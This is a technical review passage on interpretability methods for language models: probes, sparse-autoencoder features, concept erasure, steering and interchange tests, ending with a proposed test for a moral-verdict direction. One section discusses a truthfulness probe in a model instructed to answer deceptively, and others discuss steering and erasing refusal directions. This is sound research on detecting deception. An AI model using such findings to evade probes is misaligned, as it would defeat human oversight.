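A model can easily hold information it does not use. Layers only add to the residual stream, so a trace of the text's words can survive even if nothing uses it. Fadnavis and colleagues could predict dates from the activations of Pythia 1.4B, another small model, before it was trained (R² of 0.96). The base Gemma's framing information could be such a trace.

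When a model holds redundant copies of information, it uses the information but doesn't depend on any single copy. Suppose an activation holds three numbers, each +1 for comforting and −1 for mocking, and the verdict follows the majority. For mocking, changing one number to +1 or to zero leaves the verdict the same, but changing two to +1 reverses it. A sign of redundancy is that changing the copies together has a much larger effect than the separate changes added together. In the date study, the joint effect of the four directions was about 59 times what their separate effects would suggest. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports something similar for morality. Across 13 open models, different ethical systems had distinguishable directions, but one direction could often replace another with a similar effect on the model.

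That study places its directions in a shared subspace, so the accounts can overlap. In the simplest version of the subspace account, each dimension carries a different part of the moral information, such as harm in one and dishonesty in another. A mean difference combines these parts in fixed proportions, so it suits some texts better than others. The tuned Gemma fits this account fairly well. Removing four directions eliminated most of the framing effect, but one mean difference hardly steered the model.

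In a nonlinear code, the meaning of one number depends on another. Suppose acceptable acts have activations (1, 1) or (−1, −1), unacceptable ones have (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and the verdict is the product of the two numbers. Both classes average (0, 0), so their mean difference is zero, and a linear probe can reach at most 75% accuracy. Adding 2 to the first number turns (−1, 1) into (1, 1) and raises the verdict, but it turns (−1, −1) into (1, −1) and lowers it.

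Linear probes often distinguish good conduct from bad almost perfectly, so models can't be encoding that distinction in a purely nonlinear form. They could still encode finer moral distinctions that way. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) used linear probes to predict people's ratings of texts on ten moral categories. In the best model, the probes accounted for at most 26% of the variation overall, and 34% for care and harm, the easiest category. The models may encode the rest nonlinearly or not at all.

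## How can a researcher find the direction a verdict depends on?

Researchers can search for this direction in several ways, and each optimises something different. *CausalGym* (Arora et al., 2024) is a benchmark of grammar tasks that compares such methods by how much an interchange along each direction changes a model's answer. Distributed Alignment Search, which trains a direction on the results of interchanges, did best, but it had an advantage because it was the only method compared that optimised something close to the score.

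| Method | What it optimises | What a positive result establishes by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | Predictions of the labels | The activations contain information about the label |
| Mean difference | Distance between shifted activations and their partners | The class averages differ along this direction |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Reconstruction of activations from a few features at a time | Nothing about the label until someone selects and tests features |
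| Interchange-trained direction | The model's answer after an interchange | Some change along this direction can produce the answer |
| Erasure | The smallest change that hides the label from linear probes | The answer depended on something that the erasure removed |

### Taking a probe direction apart

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned directions:

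h ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

Here b is a fixed offset, d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i is how active the feature is on a given text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, so most f_i are zero on any one text. Training uses no labels, but many features match recognisable concepts.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an autoencoder with 16,384 features to take apart a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model had instructions to answer deceptively when judging factual statements True or False. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, and its score splits into contributions from the features:

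w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i) + constant

The researchers ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, |w·d_i|, and separately by how much a small change in f_i affected the gap between the True and False logits. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. The researchers then subtracted selected features from the activation and counted how many answers flipped.

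Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model still answered True or False every time. The difference shrank to 12.2% against 8.5% when the researchers ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other.

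Another comparison used sets of 16 features. A procedure chose one set by searching for the features whose actual contributions, f_i(w·d_i), best reproduced the probe's score.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 40% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 5% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
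| Strongest effect on the logit gap for a small change | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Taking activity into account nearly tripled the number of flipped answers, because a large weight has little effect if the quantity it multiplies hardly varies. Haufe and colleagues make a similar argument for multiplying a filter by the covariance. But inactivity can't be the whole explanation. The 16 most aligned features made up 13.9% of the activation's length and the features high on both lists made up only 5.7%, yet removing the features high on both lists flipped twice as many answers.

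Removing the entire probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so this probe had found a direction that affects the output. Removing the features high on both lists changed the probe's score by only 5%, so most of their effect on the answers probably came from parts of the features at right angles to the probe. This casts doubt on Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that these features account for most of the probe direction's effect.

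It's also unclear whether the features concern truth. In one test, 86 of 90 flips went from True to False, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. A general preference for the word "True" would produce the same pattern. The study covers only one model and one layer. The researchers left out a logistic probe because its most important features depended on the penalty. The top-30 lists with no penalty and with a strong one shared only about four features, although the probe's accuracy stayed at 98% or higher.

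### Why removing a probe direction proves little

A model may still use the information a probe detects even if its verdict survives the removal of the probe's direction. Belrose and colleagues prove in *LEACE* (2023) that, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy, linear probes can't achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. Removing one direction can leave those averages different, so another linear probe could still recover some of the information.

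The proof in one direction uses the fact that replacing every activation with its class average can't raise a linear probe's expected convex loss. If the averages are equal, the replacement makes the probe's output constant, so the probe can't have beaten a constant guess. In the other direction, if the averages differ, a small step from zero weights along the mean difference lowers the cross-entropy, so some probe does beat a constant guess.

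Removing a unit direction u changes the difference between the averages to

Δμ′ = Δμ − (u·Δμ)u

The remaining difference is zero only if u lies along Δμ. If the cosine between u and Δμ is c, the remaining difference is √(1 − c²) times its original length. Removing a probe direction at 45 degrees to the mean difference therefore leaves 71% of that difference, and removing Wu and Shi's probe direction for malice would have left more than 99.999%. In the earlier example with a loud and a quiet number, removing the classifier's direction leaves the loud number almost unchanged, and a new probe on it would still have an AUROC of 0.76.

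Elazar and colleagues addressed this by removing one probe direction after another. When Belrose and colleagues did the same for parts of speech in BERT, they deleted 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, but a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common label. Deleting that many dimensions also damages unrelated information.

Removing the mean difference makes the averages equal in one step, but it also deletes all the variation within each class along that direction. The LEACE method makes the smallest change that equalises the averages. For two classes its formula reduces to

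h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·Δμ)]·Δμ

where μ is the overall average and w is the best linear classifier, Σ⁻¹Δμ. The classifier measures how much of the concept is present, and the mean difference is the direction along which that amount comes out. In the loud-and-quiet example, the average squared change is 1.2 with this formula and 5.0 with ordinary removal of the mean difference.

Erasing a concept can also damage other information, which makes the model look more dependent on the concept than it is. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B and measured how many bits per byte the model needed to encode ordinary text afterwards. This rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that also equalises the averages. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69.

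Making the class averages equal doesn't remove all information about the classes. In the earlier nonlinear example, both classes average (0, 0), yet a straight boundary classifies 75% of cases correctly. This is consistent with the theorem because accuracy isn't a convex loss. Similarly, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that some linear scores can still rank the classes better than chance, as measured by AUROC, although a fully optimized probe gives every example the same score. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear and could use the remaining information.

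### Medical errors that steering did not correct

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested both adding and removing directions on medical exam questions. Liu studied the errors that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made after reasoning at length on questions it answered correctly in at least 60% of its attempts. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind.

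Liu tested 29 ways of adding fixed directions on 1,273 questions, including mean differences, probe weights, additions at several layers, and combinations of up to five directions. None reliably raised accuracy. Adding the mean difference for the detected type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to +2.4). In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, 38 to 56% of the answers changed, so the additions were strong enough to affect the model's answers. Adding a direction shared by all types of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

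Erasing the mean difference between correct attempts and these errors lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing ten random directions raised it by 0.3 on average. Liu suggests that the direction overlaps with activity needed to answer the questions, but notes that the direction itself may be needed for correct reasoning. In either case, a probe trained to detect errors may be picking up activity that helps the model avoid them.

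The paper calls the erasure LEACE in places, but according to a footnote it was ordinary removal of the mean difference. It may therefore have deleted much more variation than removing a random direction did. A version that accounted for within-class variation caused a drop of only 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

The failure to correct errors is only partly relevant to moral verdicts. Correcting exam answers means moving one answer to A and another to C, and a fixed vector doesn't contain the right letter for each question. A moral verdict on a yes-or-no question always moves along the same scale. Liu successfully used the same software to steer refusals, which also have a consistent direction.

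### What the logit lens misses

The logit lens applies a model's final normalisation and output weights to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. This gives a list of the words that the activation already makes most likely. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found that steering can work where the logit lens finds nothing.

Nadaf's steering directions were function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples. Each is the average activation on prompts with worked examples of a task minus the average on prompts without them. The experiment covered 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in six models. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering produced the right answer more than 10% of the time, while the logit lens ranked it among the top ten words no more than 10% of the time at any layer. For capitals in the base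 Llama-3.1-8B, steering succeeded 88% of the time and the lens 5.6%. In three combinations, the lens succeeded and steering failed.

A trained probe is a broader test because it can fit weights to any direction. The lens can only use the output weights, so it misses information that later layers have yet to convert into words. Nadaf trained a small nonlinear probe on the same unsteered activations and recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. For the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the lens found the answer 8% of the time and the probe 91%. The same probe trained on shuffled answers scored 35%. This control mattered for a task about the colours of objects. The probe scored 82 to 88%, but the shuffled version did at least as well because a few common colours cover most of the answers.

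The remaining five cases don't show that a direction can steer without being decodable. A function vector is a difference between two averages, so by the LEACE theorem some linear probe can distinguish prompts with examples from prompts without them. Nadaf used decoders to look for the answer, such as "Paris", but the vector apparently carries the task, which is naming the capital. Similarly, the lens might show neither "Yes" nor "No" at a layer that already contains what the moral verdict depends on. This happened with the framing directions in the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B at layer 20.

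### Effects that the model does not ordinarily produce

A direction trained on interchanges certainly changes the answer, but perhaps through a dormant pathway. A network from Makelov and colleagues with one input x and three internal numbers shows that such a pathway can be hard to detect:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

Only the third number carries the input to the output. Yet if we replace the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with its value from another input x′, the internal numbers become ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is x′, exactly as if the third number had changed. In the earlier two-number example, copying the whole activation exposed the problem because the verdict stayed the same. Here, copying the whole activation also gives x′, so it doesn't expose the problem. Interchanging the first and second numbers separately does, because neither interchange has any effect.

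In the name-completion task, Makelov and colleagues found such a direction among the 3,072 hidden numbers of one MLP in GPT-2 Small. An interchange along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, whereas copying all 3,072 numbers slightly strengthened that preference. The MLP converts its hidden numbers into an output of only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer can't affect the output. When they removed the direction's component in those dimensions, its effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, with its effect falling only from 141% to 128%. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem, which is reassuring because most moral steering happens there.

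In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition also rejects intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the real cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the coordinates of the three-number network turns the suspicious direction into the ordinary one.

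The loss used to train a direction affects the size of its effect. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the target answer, so it rewards a larger effect than the model would produce on its own. On CausalGym, the median score of Distributed Alignment Search was two to three times that of copying the entire activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced cross-entropy with the squared distance from the natural change in the answer. In all 14 models they tested, the effect of a direction at the last layer fell close to the natural change.

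### Using values that real texts produce

Steering can also exaggerate a direction's role by pushing activations beyond their usual range. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) examined an autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to unfamiliar names. Steering along it at the published strength made the model decline to answer 79% of the time, up from 33%. The researchers then set the feature at a single token. A value near the top of its natural range changed the rate by 1.5 points, within the margin of error, while the value reached by the published steering changed it by 12 points.

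Che and Li also tested mean differences between known and unknown names by swapping components between the two. For installation, they gave a known name the component from an unknown one and measured how much of the natural difference in declining appeared. For removal, they gave an unknown name the component from a known one and measured how much of the difference disappeared. In Llama 3.1 8B, installation produced 89% of the difference, but removal eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, installation produced 27% and removal eliminated 61%.

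If the output were linear, installing and removing the component would give equal figures, because the component changes by the same amount in both cases. The Llama result is what we would expect if any one of several signals is enough to make the model decline, since removing one leaves the others in place. The Gemma result fits a model that needs several signals together. Some of the asymmetry may also come from counting answers, since a shift in the logits is counted only if it changes the model's answer.

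Removing a direction in one place can also leave the information intact elsewhere in the model. Setting a refusal direction to zero at one layer and token lowered refusals by 5 points, but removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

### A test for one moral verdict

A researcher can combine these methods to test the verdict on "Was this justified?". Suppose they have 400 pairs like the one about comforting or mocking a crying child. They use 200 to fit directions, 100 to choose layers, penalties and strengths, and 100 for the final measurements. They keep all versions of a scenario in the same group, so that a direction can't score well just because it was fitted to details of the same story.

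The researcher first copies the whole activation from the comforting text into the mocking one at each candidate layer and token. Comparing directions is of little use where this hardly changes the verdict. Where the verdict does change, the researcher fits a mean difference, logistic probes at several penalties with and without standardising, and a direction trained by interchange to reproduce the natural change in the verdict. Fitting them all on the same pairs avoids the label mismatch in the whistleblower study.

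A researcher needs to test each direction at two scales. The first is the natural gap, which for a unit direction u is the difference between the class means along it, u·(μ₊ − μ₋). Pushes of half, one and two gaps test whether differences of an ordinary size affect the verdict. The researcher then repeats the comparison with strengths set so that each direction disturbs unrelated text equally, as Sadeghi and Becker did, so that a probe with a tiny natural gap also gets a substantial push.

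The controls include at least 20 random directions and probes fitted to shuffled labels. Another control could be a non-moral direction taken from pairs about prudence, such as inspecting or forgetting a tent, and matched to the moral direction in length, layer and token. This direction will probably move the moral verdict too, because Liga and colleagues found that moral and non-moral approval directions are similar. The useful figure is therefore the moral direction's effect minus the non-moral direction's, which is how La Cava and Tagarelli measured moral specificity.

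For addition and removal, write z for the gap between the Yes and No logits. The researcher interchanges the components along u and calculates

installation = [z(mocking, with comforting's component) − z(mocking)] / [z(comforting) − z(mocking)]

removal = [z(comforting) − z(comforting, with mocking's component)] / [z(comforting) − z(mocking)]

after averaging the top and bottom of each fraction over all the test pairs. If comforting has an average z of 3 and mocking −1, and installation raises mocking to 1, the direction supplies half of the difference. Erasing the concept with LEACE at one layer, and then at all of them, checks whether other copies compensate.

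Finally, the researcher repeats the measurements with new stories and new questions, including "Was this wrong?", a six-point rating, and a choice between lettered options.

| Result | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Copying the whole activation works, but no single direction does | The verdict depends on several dimensions or on a nonlinear code |
| The mean difference works on both scales and the probe on neither | The probe's weights point away from what the later layers use |
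| The probe works at equal disturbance but not at its natural gap | The later layers respond to the probe direction, but ordinary differences along it are too small to matter |
| Random or shuffled-label directions work as well | The push disturbs the model in a general way |
| Installation works and removal doesn't | The direction is enough to change the verdict, but the model has other copies of the information |
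| Removal works and installation doesn't | The verdict needs this direction together with something else |
| The matched non-moral direction works as well | The direction carries general approval |
| "Yes" becomes more likely for "Was this wrong?" too | The direction favours an answer word |
| The effect disappears with new stories or questions | The direction depends on the wording used to fit it |

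A direction passes if installing and removing it both have large effects on the verdict at natural values, and if those effects exceed those of every control and persist with new wordings. The researcher could then conclude that the model uses this direction for this kind of verdict at this layer and token. Other directions could still pass too, since two directions that share a component can both change the verdict through it.
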